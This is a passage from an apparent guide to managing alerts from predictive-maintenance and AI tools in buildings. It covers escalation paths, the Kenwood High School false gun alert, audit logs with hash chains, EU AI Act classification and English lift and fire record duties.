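Their BMS software relied on fixed alarm limits and didn't group alerts with the same cause. All ten people felt they had too few staff and too little money. One of them, a consultant, said maintenance teams very commonly "do the quick fix rather than the right fix".

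Opening an alert didn't always give staff the information they needed. The building management system often lacked the machine's location or its connections to other equipment, so someone had to go and look. One university stored sensor data for only three days, so a manager who opened an alert on the fourth day could no longer see the readings behind it. Staff discussed repairs by phone, email and work order, all separate from the system.

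Ten interviews are too few to show how common a backlog of 100,000 is, and the products have improved since 2016. But a more accurate model wouldn't fix understaffing or add a missing address to a message. In *Pilot Study for Determining HVAC Fault Prevalence from Fault Monitoring Data*, the pilot for the fault study, Newman, Lerond and colleagues (2020) examined over two years of reports from 12 campus buildings and still found many duplicate alarms. They also had trouble checking faults against work orders that staff had typed in by hand. A firm with the same trouble can't easily tell whether anyone acted on a warning.

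### What alarm-management standards require

Refineries and chemical plants have dealt with alarm overload for decades, and three documents describe how: EEMUA 191, a guide from an association of companies that use industrial equipment; ISA-18.2, an American standard; and IEC 62682, its international counterpart. All three are written for plants where an operator controls the process from a screen, so a building owner has to adapt them.

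Under the standards, an alarm is a signal that needs a timely response from an operator. Before adding one, a team writes down the likely cause, what happens if nobody acts, what the operator should do and how long they have to do it. The team bases the alarm's priority on the consequences and the time available. If nobody needs to do anything, the signal belongs in a log or a report.

They also set targets for how many alarms one person should get. A common benchmark is an average of about one every ten minutes, or roughly 150 a day. More than ten in ten minutes is a flood. Only about 5% of alarms should have high priority.

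Some of this suits a prediction about next week, and some of it suits only an alarm that needs action now.

| Requirement | Urgent alarm, such as an AHU coil close to freezing | Weekly "likely to fail" warning |
|---|---|---|
| Defined response | Follow a written procedure immediately | Inspect a stated part of the machine |
| Owner | Whoever is on duty | A named engineer, with a deputy |
| Priority | Harm, and minutes available | Danger, cost of a failure, and days available |
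| Limit on numbers | Alarms per operator in ten minutes | Visits that the technicians can make in a week |
| Acknowledgement | Within minutes | Within a few working hours |

The limit on the number of warnings needs the most adapting. The example tool produces 195 warnings a year, or about four a week. A refinery operator could receive all 195 in a day and a half without exceeding the benchmark, but if each inspection takes half a day, four warnings will occupy a technician for two days a week. The firm should therefore limit the number of inspection visits the warnings require.

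Requiring a response to every alarm would probably help buildings most. Many of the 120 monthly AHU faults need no action this week. The firm could put those on a monthly list for the controls engineer, so staff would no longer have to look for lift warnings among them.

### The cancelled alert at Kenwood High School

A warning can also reach too many people. On 20 October 2025, a student, Taki Allen, was eating Doritos outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. The school system uses software from Omnilert to search security-camera images for guns, and the software flagged Allen. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) reports that Omnilert's monitoring staff reviewed the alert and forwarded it.

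Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff & Community Update* (2025) gives the times. The alert went out at 7:04 p.m. By 7:06, two of the school system's safety managers and a safe-schools facilitator with the county police had reviewed and cancelled it. At 7:17 the principal reported the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school. School hours were over, so the officer called the local precinct. The first police officer arrived at 7:23, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. Allen told The Baltimore Banner that police pointed guns at him, handcuffed him and searched him, and found only the bag.

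The people responsible for checking the alert got it right within two minutes. The failure came afterwards. Maryland's inspector general for education traced much of it in a report that The Baltimore Banner covered in November 2025. Fifteen people had received the alert, five in the school system and ten in the police department. The principal opened it from a text message, followed a link to the video and paused it to zoom in. The inspector general found that someone zooming in on a phone could overlook the text message announcing the cancellation. The principal noticed that message only after speaking to police, who by then had cleared the school grounds.

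Under the school system's rules, only its central safety staff validate or cancel alerts, and other administrators receive copies "for awareness purposes". This distinction is hard to maintain when the copy contains a picture of what may be a gun, because a principal who believes a student is armed will understandably want to act.

The message also lost information as people passed it on. In Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert*, the students' lawyers allege that the principal sent the officer a screenshot of the alert without checking whether it was still active. A screenshot doesn't update when someone cancels the original. The officers who drove to the school received a report of a suspicious person with a weapon, and the published timeline doesn't mention anyone checking the alert's status before they left.

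Omnilert maintains that its system worked as designed, because it detected a possible threat and forwarded it for human review. A company spokesman blamed the alert on the lighting, the bag's colouring and the way Allen was holding it, according to Campus Safety's *Bag of Chips Mistaken for Gun by Maryland High School*. The inspector general instead attributed it to the position and angle of Allen's hand. The school system also defended the technology. It promised reminders in its annual training about which messages are only for awareness, and told administrators to take concerns directly to the executives in charge of safety or schools.

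More training may help a little, but people can still miss a cancellation on their phones. The inspector general couldn't confirm that the original training took place, because nobody produced attendance records. The report also recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts and having everyone use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, which seems more likely to work.

Four students sued Omnilert, the county, the school board and individual officials in November 2026. The lawsuit alleges that the schools had "no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts" (Griffith, 2026, *Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips*). The school system did have a written protocol, and staff followed it until 7:06. But the protocol may not have been adequate, because the inspector general found that it let cancelled alerts reach the police as if they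 were active.

### An escalation path for one lift warning

An escalation path specifies how a warning passes to people with more authority or skill, and within what time limits. Suppose the silent pilot for the lifts in the example portfolio has ended. At 7:00 on a Monday, the tool marks lift 7 "likely to fail" because its motor has been drawing more current than usual.

The time limits should depend on how quickly machines fail. In the portfolio, a correct warning precedes a failure by up to a week. If failures are spread evenly over the seven days, about one-seventh of them happen during each day of delay, before anyone arrives. The tool gives 48 correct warnings a year and averting a failure saves £2,000, so a one-day delay on every warning costs about £13,700 a year. With a delay of just over four days, such as from Monday morning to Friday afternoon, the visits cost more than they save.

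The firm might therefore agree on the following path with its lift contractor.

| Deadline | What should have happened | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 7:00 | The warning opens a job for the contractor's duty lift engineer, and the firm's helpdesk can see it | If no list has arrived by 8:00, the helpdesk reports an outage |
| Monday 9:00 | The engineer has accepted the job | The helpdesk phones the engineer, then the deputy |
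| Monday 10:00 | The engineer or deputy has accepted it | The helpdesk phones the contractor's service manager |
| Monday 12:00 | Someone at the contractor has accepted it | The facilities manager calls a second lift contractor |
| Tuesday 17:00 | A lift engineer has inspected the lift and recorded the result | The facilities manager sends the second contractor that evening |

Even this fairly strict path takes up to 34 hours. If every inspection in the portfolio took that long, about ten of the 48 failures would happen before the inspection, and the yearly gain would fall from £57,000 to about £38,000.

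A warning should count as accepted only when a named person has agreed to do the work it calls for. An automatic read receipt shows only that a phone displayed the message. Unanswered warnings should stay open. If they expire, the busiest weeks will have the fewest open warnings, because staff will have had less time to answer them.

The message should give the lift's number and address, the reading that caused the warning, the time of the last data and the deadline for the visit. The engineer also needs permission to spend a modest amount, say £500, without asking. Otherwise the repair may wait a fortnight for someone to approve a quotation.

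#### Who may stop the lift

The tool can't stop the lift, for the reasons given in the discussion of automatic action, but the lift engineer can after making sure that the car is empty and that reception knows. A warning about motor current is usually not enough reason to stop the lift before the inspection.

If there is also a physical sign of danger, such as a car that stops above floor level, the facilities manager should be able to take the lift out of service before an engineer arrives. Only a lift engineer should be able to return it to service, so that a lift is easier to stop than to restart.

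#### Nights and weekends

The Kenwood alert came after school hours, so it took a different route, which firms often give much less thought to. In the portfolio, an ordinary prediction that arrives on Saturday can wait until Monday if the lift is little used at weekends, but it probably can't wait in a hospital or a block of flats, where the contract should provide for weekend visits.

A warning that suggests danger, such as an abnormal brake reading, should go by phone to the on-call lift engineer at any hour. If the engineer doesn't answer within 15 minutes, the call should go to a second engineer, and then to a manager who can have the lift taken out of service. Trapped passengers need an emergency phone in the car, and their call should never depend on the predictive tool.

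The helpdesk should send a practice warning at night, clearly marked as a test, to check that it reaches someone, because a phone number that works during the day may ring in an empty office at night.

#### How a cancellation reaches everyone

Suppose the supplier finds on Monday afternoon that the high current reading came from a faulty meter. The lift engineer agrees and cancels the warning, but a technician is already on the way and the facilities manager has told a tenant that the lift may be out of service on Tuesday.

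The safest arrangement is a single job record that everyone opens to see the current status. After a cancellation, "cancelled" should appear across the top of every page and image, including the enlarged ones. Messages should link to the record, and staff shouldn't forward screenshots. The cancellation should give a name and a reason, and go to everyone who received the warning and anyone they passed it on to. The helpdesk should treat the cancellation as incomplete until the technician who accepted the job has confirmed it.

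The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law recommends something similar for schools. It wants cancellations to appear automatically in the police dispatch system, and it wants dispatchers to check an alert's status before they send officers. For a lift, the contractor's dispatcher would check the job record before sending a technician.

A short list of recipients also helps. For lift 7, the engineer, the deputy and the helpdesk need the warning on Monday morning. The facilities manager needs it only if the escalation path reaches noon, the lift has to stop or the repair is expensive, but can look at the record at any time.

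#### Overruling the tool, and disagreements

A lift engineer may overrule a "likely to fail" warning after inspecting the lift, or with good evidence that the data was wrong. The facilities manager shouldn't cancel one from a desk, because cancelling warnings at random loses money. Anyone may overrule a "no warning" result. For example, if a cleaner reports a grinding noise, the helpdesk should open a job, because the noise is better evidence than the result from a tool that doesn't measure sound.

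The lawyers in the Kenwood case also want designated reviewers to agree before anyone overrides a cancellation. This makes sense when the response is armed police. Reopening a cancelled lift warning leads to a £200 visit, so the firm should let any engineer or manager do it alone.

The contractor and the manager will sometimes disagree after the inspection. A contractor paid for each repair has a reason to find faults, and one paid a fixed fee has a reason not to. If the contractor wants to replace a £6,000 motor and the manager doubts that it is necessary, the manager can ask for the measurements and a second opinion. The firm should require them to settle the disagreement within a set time, perhaps two working days, because the motor may fail while they wait.

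Disagreements about danger need a different rule. If either the manager or the engineer thinks the lift is unsafe, it stays out of service until a second lift engineer, from another company if possible, has inspected it. The manager can't overrule the engineer to satisfy complaining tenants, and the contractor can't dismiss the manager's concern by phone.

### When the tool is down

A Monday with no warnings can mean that all 60 machines are fine or that the tool has stopped working. To tell which, the firm should require a message every week, even when there is nothing to report, such as "60 machines checked, 58 with data, no warnings". If the message doesn't arrive by 8:00, the helpdesk tells the controls engineer, who contacts the supplier. The two machines without data also need attention.

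A short outage isn't very expensive. The tool saves the portfolio £57,000 over 50 weeks, so a week's outage costs about £1,100 on average. The bigger risk is that staff assume somebody is still watching the machines. During an outage, the firm should mark every machine "not checked", keep the fixed inspections and ordinary BMS alarms, and continue working on warnings that were already open. If the firm had lengthened the service interval for its office AHUs, it should return to the old interval when an outage lasts more than, say, two weeks.

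When the tool is back in service, the supplier should process the data from the missed weeks and send only the warnings that still apply. Adding three-week-old warnings to Monday's list would use up visits on machines that may already have failed or been repaired.

The tool may be working while its warnings fail to arrive, for example after the contractor changes its email system. Sending a practice warning through the whole path each month would reveal this. The helpdesk can record how long each person takes to accept the job, which helps the firm judge whether the two-hour limit is realistic.

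### Grouping and suppressing warnings

Grouping warnings by cause would have helped the operators whom Balaji and colleagues interviewed. If a chiller stops on a hot day, all 40 air handling units (AHUs) may start to supply warm air, and the facilities manager needs one message about the chiller instead of 40 about the AHUs.

But a group can hide a real fault. Suppose one of the 40 AHUs also has a failing fan and weak airflow. If the software puts every AHU fault from that afternoon into the chiller group, a technician who repairs the chiller will close the fan fault along with the rest. The software should therefore group only faults of the same kind, and recheck every machine before it closes the group. In this example, the supply air temperature would return to normal on all 40 units, but the low-airflow fault would stay open.

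Suppression, which means not showing a warning, is riskier. Crowe and colleagues found in their earlier paper that 34% of the AHUs accounted for 80% of the days with faults, counting each fault separately. In the portfolio this would be about 14 units. A manager could remove four-fifths of the AHU messages by muting those 14, but would then get no warnings about the machines with the most reported faults.

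Muting one fault on one machine for a limited time is safer. ISA-18.2 calls this shelving. An operator hides an alarm, the system keeps a list of hidden alarms, and each one comes back when its time runs out. In a building, a firm might shelve a damper fault that it has decided to repair in the spring. The fault would disappear from the weekly list until March, but a new fault on the same AHU would still appear.

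Repeat warnings are harder to judge. Suppose the tool flags an AHU, a technician finds nothing, and the tool flags it again the next Monday. About 25% of the tool's warnings are correct, so if technicians recognise a coming failure only half the time, there is a 14% chance that the first warning was real. That is above the 10% at which a visit is worthwhile, provided that the second visit can find what the first one missed. The firm should therefore send somebody with better instruments rather than mute the machine for a month. If technicians recognise 80% of coming failures, the chance falls to about 6%, and waiting a week or two is reasonable for an office AHU, but the firm shouldn't mute repeat warnings about lifts.

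A warning system may need to filter out most of its flags before alerting staff. According to Matthews, Omnilert's monitoring process removed 96% of the objects that its software first flagged in Baltimore County, and fewer than 1% of the alerts that it forwarded required a call to the police. These figures imply that fewer than one in 2,500 of the original flags required such a call. Without the filter, school staff would have received about 25 times as many alerts.

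The figures don't include how many real guns the software or the filter missed. A supplier that reports only how many alerts it removed leaves out the risk that the filter will remove an alert about a real gun. Omnilert also faces a lawsuit alleging that its software failed to detect a handgun before a fatal school shooting in Nashville in January 2025. The allegations concern matters such as camera placement and lighting, not the filter, and have not been proven in court.

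FDD software can report hundreds of trivial faults and still miss a failing fan, so the number of faults it reports is not a good reason to think, as Crowe and colleagues suggest, that missed faults are probably not a major practical problem. A firm that groups or suppresses warnings should keep a record of the hidden ones and compare them with its breakdowns every few months. If a hidden warning came before a breakdown, the rule that hid it needs to change.

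## What must the records show, and who will use them?

The published times of the Kenwood alert show that the reviewers cancelled it within two minutes and that the serious mistakes came later. Without those times, people might easily have blamed the reviewers. An audit trail is a time-ordered record that lets an outsider reconstruct what a tool produced, what people did and why. A folder of signed weekly lists doesn't qualify, because it doesn't show what data the tool had or what anybody checked.

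A record's contents should depend on who will use it. A controls engineer who wants to improve the tool needs the outcome for every machine, including those that drew no warning, and the software version behind each output, but has little need for names. A firm defending itself after an accident needs names, times and reasons, and some way to show that nobody edited them later. A regulator usually wants particular documents, such as a lift examination report, and may not be interested in the tool's error rate.

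Records designed around the regulator's list can omit details needed to trace a particular assessment. A firm could have a complete RICS system register and a full set of written reliability decisions and still not know which version of the tool assessed lift 7 last Monday.

### The log of one warning

If the engineer who answered Monday's warning about lift 7 found a dry bearing, a good log entry might look like this.

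| Field | Entry for lift 7 | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Entry number | 1,147 | Noticing a missing entry |
| Input data | Motor current, speed and door status for the past seven days, with a link to the stored readings | Running the model again |
| Sensor state | Last reading at 6:00; 166 of 168 hourly readings arrived; meter calibrated in March | Telling a faulty lift from a faulty meter |
| Model version | 3.2, installed on 4 February | Finding out whether an update changed the result |
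| Threshold version | 0.60, which the facilities manager approved after the pilot | Explaining why this score produced a warning |
| Output | "Likely to fail", score 0.71, Monday 7:00 | Comparing the prediction with what happened |
| Time seen | Delivered 7:00, opened 8:31, accepted 8:40 | Finding delays |
| Reviewer | Duty lift engineer, staff code L4 | Asking the right person |
| Decision | Inspect by Tuesday 17:00 | Checking whether the work happened on time |
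| Reason | Current 18% above normal for four days, and no recent repair explains it | Judging the decision on what the engineer knew |
| Action | Inspected Tuesday 11:15, greased a dry bearing | Counting the warning as correct |
| Later outcome | Current normal from Wednesday, no breakdown by the next Monday | Checking that the repair worked |

A score of 0.71 triggers a warning at a threshold of 0.60 but not at 0.75, so the score alone doesn't explain the output. The threshold is easy to leave out of the record because it seems like a setting rather than an event. The outcome is also easy to leave out, because somebody has to come back a week later to fill it in. The helpdesk can keep the entry open until then.

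Records for an LLM assistant should also include the question, the documents the software retrieved, and the full answer, which may differ if the question is asked again. Neubauer and colleagues recommend such logging and list the difficulty of auditing opaque models as one barrier to using AI in building operations.

### Why "no warning" outputs belong in the log

The tool produces about 56 "no warning" outputs and four warnings a week, and the records need to include both. If the firm logs only the warnings and lift 12 breaks down without one, the log won't show whether the tool produced a "no warning" output, received no data or did not run at all.

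These possibilities have different remedies. Suppose the firm logs everything and looks up the 12 failures that the tool missed in a year. Five had scores between 0.50 and 0.60, so a lower threshold would have caught them, but it would also have caused more false alarms. Four had no recent data, so the firm needs better connections. Three had good data and low scores, which suggests that the tool can't detect that kind of failure. A log of warnings alone would have shown that the tool missed these 12 failures, but not why.

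Most of these records are cheap to store. The portfolio's 3,000 outputs a year would fit on a phone. Hourly readings of 30 variables from 60 machines come to about 16 million values a year, or roughly a quarter of a gigabyte. Raw vibration recordings can be thousands of times larger, so the firm might keep only the summary figures that the model used, plus the full recordings from the weeks before a breakdown.

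### Reconstructing a failure that drew no warning

Suppose lift 12 stops between floors on a Thursday afternoon and traps two passengers for 50 minutes. Monday's output for the lift was "no warning", and the client asks an outside engineer to find out why.

The investigator starts with a poor log, a PDF of Monday's list with "no warning" beside lift 12 and the facilities manager's signature. The supplier's dashboard shows only the current score and model version, because each new value overwrites the old one. The manager remembers checking the list properly. The supplier says that no tool catches every failure, which is true but doesn't explain this one. The investigator can't tell whether the tool had data, whether the threshold had changed, or whether a more careful manager would have noticed anything, so the report will probably recommend more training.

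With a good log, the same investigator can get much further:

1. The sensor-state field shows that the last reading from lift 12 arrived on the previous Thursday at 2:10. By Monday morning it was more than four days old.
2. The version field shows that the supplier installed version 3.3 on the Saturday. The investigator runs Monday's input through both versions. Version 3.2 returns "no data", and version 3.3 reuses the last reading and returns "no warning" with a score of 0.22.
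3. The lift's own controller still has the missing readings. When the investigator adds them, version 3.3 gives a score of 0.74, above the threshold of 0.60.
4. The review fields show that the manager opened the list at 8:52 and approved it at 8:55, which is three seconds per output. But the stored copy of the screen doesn't include the time of the last reading, so a slower review wouldn't have revealed the problem either.
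5. A search of the log finds two other lifts with readings more than a day old, both still marked "no warning".

The last step may be the most valuable, because the firm can send somebody to those two lifts that afternoon. The supplier has to restore the "no data" output, and the list needs a column for the time of the last reading. The manager's three minutes are still a concern, but they didn't cause this failure.

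The reconstruction has limits. Under the firm's escalation path, a warning on Monday would have led to an inspection by Tuesday evening, but the engineer might still have found nothing. Step 3 also depended on luck, since many controllers overwrite their memory within days. The firm should copy a lift's controller data as soon as it breaks down, before a technician resets anything.

### Showing that nobody changed the log

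After an accident, several people may have a reason to alter the log. Append-only storage lets users add entries but not edit or delete them. To correct a mistake, a user adds a new entry that refers to the old one. This stops most casual tampering, although an administrator or the supplier may be able to bypass it.

Chained hashes make later changes visible. A hash function turns data of any length into a short code, and even a tiny change to the data gives a completely different code. SHA-256, a common one, produces 64 characters. The software calculates a code for each entry that also depends on the code before it:

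code for entry n = H(code for entry n − 1, H(entry n))

Here H is the hash function. Suppose somebody changes the date of lift 12's last reading from Thursday to Monday a month after the breakdown. The altered entry no longer matches its code. If the person recalculates that code, the next one stops matching, and so on through the 240 or so entries the tool has added since.

A person who controls the whole log can recalculate all 240 codes in less than a second. The firm therefore needs to store the latest code somewhere the firm can't change it, for example by emailing it to the client every Monday. Anyone can then recalculate the chain and compare the result with the client's copy. Changes to entries added since the last email remain undetectable, so a firm with more at stake might send the code daily or pay for an independent timestamp.

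A matching chain doesn't prove that an entry was true when somebody wrote it. The chain will preserve a false reading from a stuck sensor, or a technician's record of an inspection that never took place. It also can't reveal an event that nobody logged, a wrong clock, or a colleague who used the reviewer's password. To check for these problems, an investigator has to compare the log with independent records, such as the lift controller's memory or the contractor's visit records. A mismatch in the chain can also have an innocent cause, such as a damaged disk.

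For a portfolio of this size, emailing the whole weekly list to the client may be enough. It is less elegant than a hash chain, but everyone involved can understand it.

### When a building tool is high-risk under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires logging and human oversight for systems it classes as high-risk. The Act doesn't bind a firm that uses a tool only on buildings in England, but many suppliers sell the same product in both England and the EU.

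A tool can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that EU safety law already regulates, such as a lift or a gas appliance, if that law requires an outside body to assess the product, as EU lift law does. A tool can also be high-risk as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

Both routes depend on the term "safety component", which *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) redefined in July. A component now qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Tools that people use only for non-safety aspects of matters such as performance, convenience or quality control don't qualify, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

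The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) apply the idea to maintenance, although they came out in May, before the amendment. They list detecting wear in safety-related parts as a safety function. They also count false negatives as malfunctions, so a system can qualify if missing a failure would really put someone at risk. Remote services and add-ons can qualify too, not just software inside the product.

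The European Commission takes a narrower view of utilities. Its *Critical Infrastructure* page puts predictive maintenance for gas pipelines outside the high-risk category because the tool doesn't directly control safety functions and the existing safety systems keep working independently. The table applies both documents to tools a building firm might come across.

| Tool | Probable status |
|---|---|
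| AI that controls a lift's door timing and obstacle detection | High-risk, since a malfunction could injure someone |
| Lift monitoring that the supplier sells for detecting brake wear | Probably high-risk |
| Lift monitoring that the supplier sells for reducing call-outs | Unclear; depends on whether a missed failure would endanger anyone |
| AI that optimises combustion in a gas appliance | A safety component if its failure could cause carbon monoxide, fire or an explosion |
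| AI pressure sensor in a drinking-water network | High-risk |
| AI that adjusts office temperatures for comfort | Normally not high-risk |

The two rows on lift monitoring could describe the same software. The supplier determines the intended purpose through its instructions, technical documents and advertising, so "prevents lift accidents" on a website may have legal consequences that "fewer call-outs" does not. But the supplier can't avoid the test for dangerous failures by rewording its advertising. Keeping fixed lift inspections also helps here, because a missed warning is then less likely to leave passengers in danger.

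Some of the Commission's examples are hard to reconcile. Software that detects anomalies in an electricity grid's data is high-risk if it supports decisions about critical functions such as shutdown, but not if it only flags anomalies for an operator to check. One product could easily do both. Final guidelines were due by the end of 2026, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded. Until they are available, a firm should ask the supplier for the product's classification in writing, with reasons.

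The predictive tool for the portfolio's AHUs is unlikely to be high-risk if it only predicts breakdowns that make an office stuffy. The July regulation also takes machinery out of the Act's ordinary product rules and requires the Commission to write equivalent requirements into machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.

#### Duties and dates

The supplier of a high-risk system must design it to record events automatically throughout its life. Under Article 14 of the Act, the people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The firm that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it, follow the instructions for use, and monitor how the system performs. An employer must tell affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk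 system at work.

The supplier and the user must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, but they could need them for longer. A passenger injured in a lift in England, for example, usually has three years to start a claim, so a firm that deletes its logs after six months could lose evidence long before it needs it.

Under the July amendments, these duties start on 2 December 2027 for the utility category and on 2 August 2028 for safety components of products such as lifts. The original dates, in August 2026 and August 2027, were postponed because the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The rules for lifts may still change, because the Commission must specify by August 2027 where product law already gives equal protection. It can then limit some of the Act's requirements, including automatic logging.

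A supplier that lawfully sells one unit before the starting date can keep selling the same model without meeting the Act's new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. A lift-monitoring product launched in 2027 could remain on sale for years without the logging that the Act will require of a newer competitor. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030 at the latest. It is unclear how much retraining counts as a significant design change. A buyer who wants a proper log should require it in the contract instead of waiting for the Act.

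### English building records

#### The golden thread

After the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017, Dame Judith Hackitt's review proposed that every high-rise block have a reliable, up-to-date digital record, which it called the golden thread. The Building Safety Act 2022 made this a duty in England. For occupied buildings, the duty applies to those at least 18 metres or seven storeys high with at least two homes. The people legally responsible for the building, called accountable persons, must store the information electronically, keep it accurate, protect it from unauthorised access and pass it on when responsibility changes hands.

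The golden thread concerns the spread of fire and structural failure, so most of the 3,000 outputs the example portfolio's tool produces in a year don't belong there. Adding them would make the fire strategy harder to find. A report that a smoke damper failed its test does belong, along with the repair, if the failure affects how the building controls fire risk. If an LLM summarises the fire strategy, the original document must stay in the record, and the firm should label the summary with the model, the date and the person who checked it.

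#### Lift examination records

Lifts at work in Great Britain come under the Lifting Operations and Lifting Equipment Regulations 1998. A competent person must thoroughly examine a passenger lift at least every six months, or at the intervals in an examination scheme that a competent person has drawn up. The examiner writes a report that identifies the lift, any dangerous defect, the repair it needs and the latest date for the next examination. The examiner must tell the employer about a dangerous defect immediately, and must send the report to the enforcing authority if the defect poses an imminent risk of serious injury. The employer must keep each periodic report until the next one or for two years, whichever is longer.

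A year of "no warning" outputs can't replace any of this, but monitoring data could help a competent person decide what an examination scheme should cover. The firm should put the examination report's reference number in the tool's log so an engineer can compare each examination with the outputs before it. The examiner should inspect the lift before looking at those outputs, for the same reason as any other reviewer.

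The Fire Safety (England) Regulations 2022 require a further record for high-rise blocks of flats. The responsible person must check lifts for firefighters every month, record the result where residents can see it, and report a fault to the fire service if nobody can repair it within 24 hours. If lift 12 is one of these, the 24 hours start with its breakdown on Thursday, regardless of the predictive tool's output.

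### What the logging standards add

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI. Under its control on event logs, an organisation should keep logs at least while a system is in use, but can choose most of what they contain. A European version was published in Slovenia on 7 May 2026, according to the catalogue entry for ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2026). A certificate shows that an auditor examined the supplier's management system, but not that the product records sensor state or that the customer can get the log.

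ISO/IEC 24970 is more relevant because it deals only with AI logging. According to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, it sets out common capabilities, requirements and an information model for recording events, and firms are meant to use it alongside a risk management system. That fits well with failure analysis, because a team that has listed a lost data feed as a failure mode knows that the log must include the time of the last reading.

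Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, reported in June that the standard had reached its final draft and that a related European standard, prEN 18229-1, had gone out for comment. The European standard is meant to help suppliers show that they meet the AI Act's logging requirement. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German standards body's page for its own version, already uses the title "ISO/IEC 24970:2026" but labels that version a draft. A buyer should ask which edition a supplier means by "compliant", since a product built to an early draft may not match the published text.

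### Whether a court would trust the log

English criminal courts presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary, as the UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains. The presumption became notorious through the Post Office scandal, in which reportedly more than 900 people who ran local post offices were convicted between 1999 and 2015 on evidence from Horizon, a faulty accounting system. In January 2025, the government opened a consultation on changing the rule, which has since closed. *A framework to update the Common Law presumption* (Thimbleby, 2025) was still proposing a replacement that December.

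The law is less clear in civil cases, such as a client's claim for negligence. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) notes that Parliament repealed the civil rule on computer evidence in 1995 and that no presumption took its place. Mason, however, describes the presumption in *Counsel* magazine as applying generally in England and Wales. Mason adds that the threshold for rebutting it is low in principle, and that once that threshold is met, the party relying on the record has to prove the record's integrity.

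The presumption that a computer worked correctly is a poor reason for a building firm to keep a sparse log. If the passengers' lawyer finds out that lift 12's data link was dead for a week, the firm may have to prove that the rest of the record is sound. Entries on sensor state and software versions would help it do that. A court can also accept that the computer worked correctly without accepting that its prediction was right. Version 3.3, for example, processed a four-day-old reading exactly as it was programmed to.

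The presumption that a computer was working correctly can also be unfair to the other side. A tenant who disputes the log must find evidence against a system that the firm and its supplier control. *The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly*, published on Bentham's Gaze, raises this difficulty for people who challenge computer records. A firm that wants people to trust its account should let the other side's expert examine the log and rerun the model.

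### Objections to detailed logs

#### Nobody will read them

Many logs go unread, and a firm can spend money on one and learn nothing. A firm can avoid this by giving a named person a specific question to answer from the log. In the portfolio, the controls engineer could look up each month's five or so breakdowns and record what the tool had produced before each one. That would take well under an hour, and the results could go into the quarterly risk register update that RICS requires. Nobody needs to read the other 245 or so monthly entries unless something goes wrong.

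#### They can be evidence against the firm

Setting deadlines that staff can meet protects a firm better than not keeping a log. Some managers would prefer to have no log, because one that shows a "likely to fail" warning and no response for nine days would be very awkward in court. But the supplier and the contractor probably have copies of the messages, and a missing log will look worse than one that shows a delay. Without a log, the firm also can't show that it acted promptly on the other 194 warnings.

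#### They turn into staff surveillance

The viewing-time field can show that a manager approved 60 outputs in three minutes. A firm could use this to discipline people, and staff who expect that will leave the page open for half an hour while they do something else. The log would then be intrusive and would also overstate how long staff spent reviewing outputs.

The firm should agree with staff in advance how it will use the log. Routine reports can give figures for the team, and named entries can stay closed unless there is an accident, a claim or a serious complaint. Replacing names with staff codes helps a little, but colleagues can still identify someone who was the only lift engineer on duty. UK data protection law also requires the firm to tell staff about monitoring and to have a lawful reason for it. The firm should assess how the monitoring will affect staff before it begins.

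A detailed log can also protect staff, whereas a signature on a PDF places all the responsibility on the person who signed it. If a manager had ten minutes a week to review 60 outputs, the log supports the argument that the workload was the problem.

#### They contain occupants' personal data

In a block with two flats per floor, a lift's trip record can reveal when somebody comes home. Comfort ratings, access-card data and complaints typed into an LLM assistant are more obviously personal, and site-safety cameras record workers' faces.

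Most of this information is unnecessary for the audit trail. A model that predicts motor wear may need the number of trips per hour but not the floor or exact time of each trip, so the firm can discard those details before it stores the data. The RICS rules, as set out by Pullinger and Rowlands, forbid firms to upload private and confidential data to an AI system without express written consent from the people affected. Firms must also take reasonable steps to satisfy themselves that the risk is acceptable.

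The firm can delete an old entry and still check the rest of the hash chain if it keeps the entry's hash, because each code in the chain depends on that hash and not directly on the entry's text. The firm should add a random number to each entry when it is first written, and delete the number along with the entry. Otherwise, somebody could guess the text of a short deleted entry and test the guess against the hash.

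#### People write the reasons afterwards

A manager who knows that lift 12 broke down will remember Monday's decision differently. Managers therefore have to log their reasons before they know the outcome. The software can accept a late reason but should record when it was written, so that an investigator can give it less weight.

A reviewer can record a reason on time without having thought about the output. If the firm demands a reason for every output, it will get "data looks normal" 60 times a week. It should ask for one only when somebody overrules the tool, postpones a visit or cancels a warning. For other outputs, a tick beside "data arrived" and "graph checked" is more informative than a sentence. If an LLM drafts the reason, the log should record that.

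### How long to keep the records

Data protection law bars firms from keeping personal data longer than they need it, but the prospect of a claim gives them a reason to keep records longer. In England, a client usually has six years to sue for breach of contract, or 12 if the contract is a deed. Claims over hidden defects in buildings can come as late as 15 years afterwards. The periods below are suggestions for the example firm, except where the law sets a minimum.

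| Record | How long | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs, versions, decisions and outcomes | Six years, or 12 under a deed | Contract claims |
| Ordinary sensor readings | Two years | Testing each software update on past data |
| Readings from the month before a breakdown | As long as the output log | Reconstruction |
| Periodic lift examination reports | Until the next report or two years, whichever is longer | Legal minimum |
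| Golden-thread information | As long as the duty applies to the building | Legal requirement |
| AI-marked façade photographs and the surveyor's decision | 15 years | Claims over hidden defects |
| Site-camera video with no incident | About a month | Privacy |

After an accident or a threatened claim, the firm should suspend deletion of all related records. It must also tell the supplier, whose software may be deleting readings automatically.

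### Getting the supplier's part of the log

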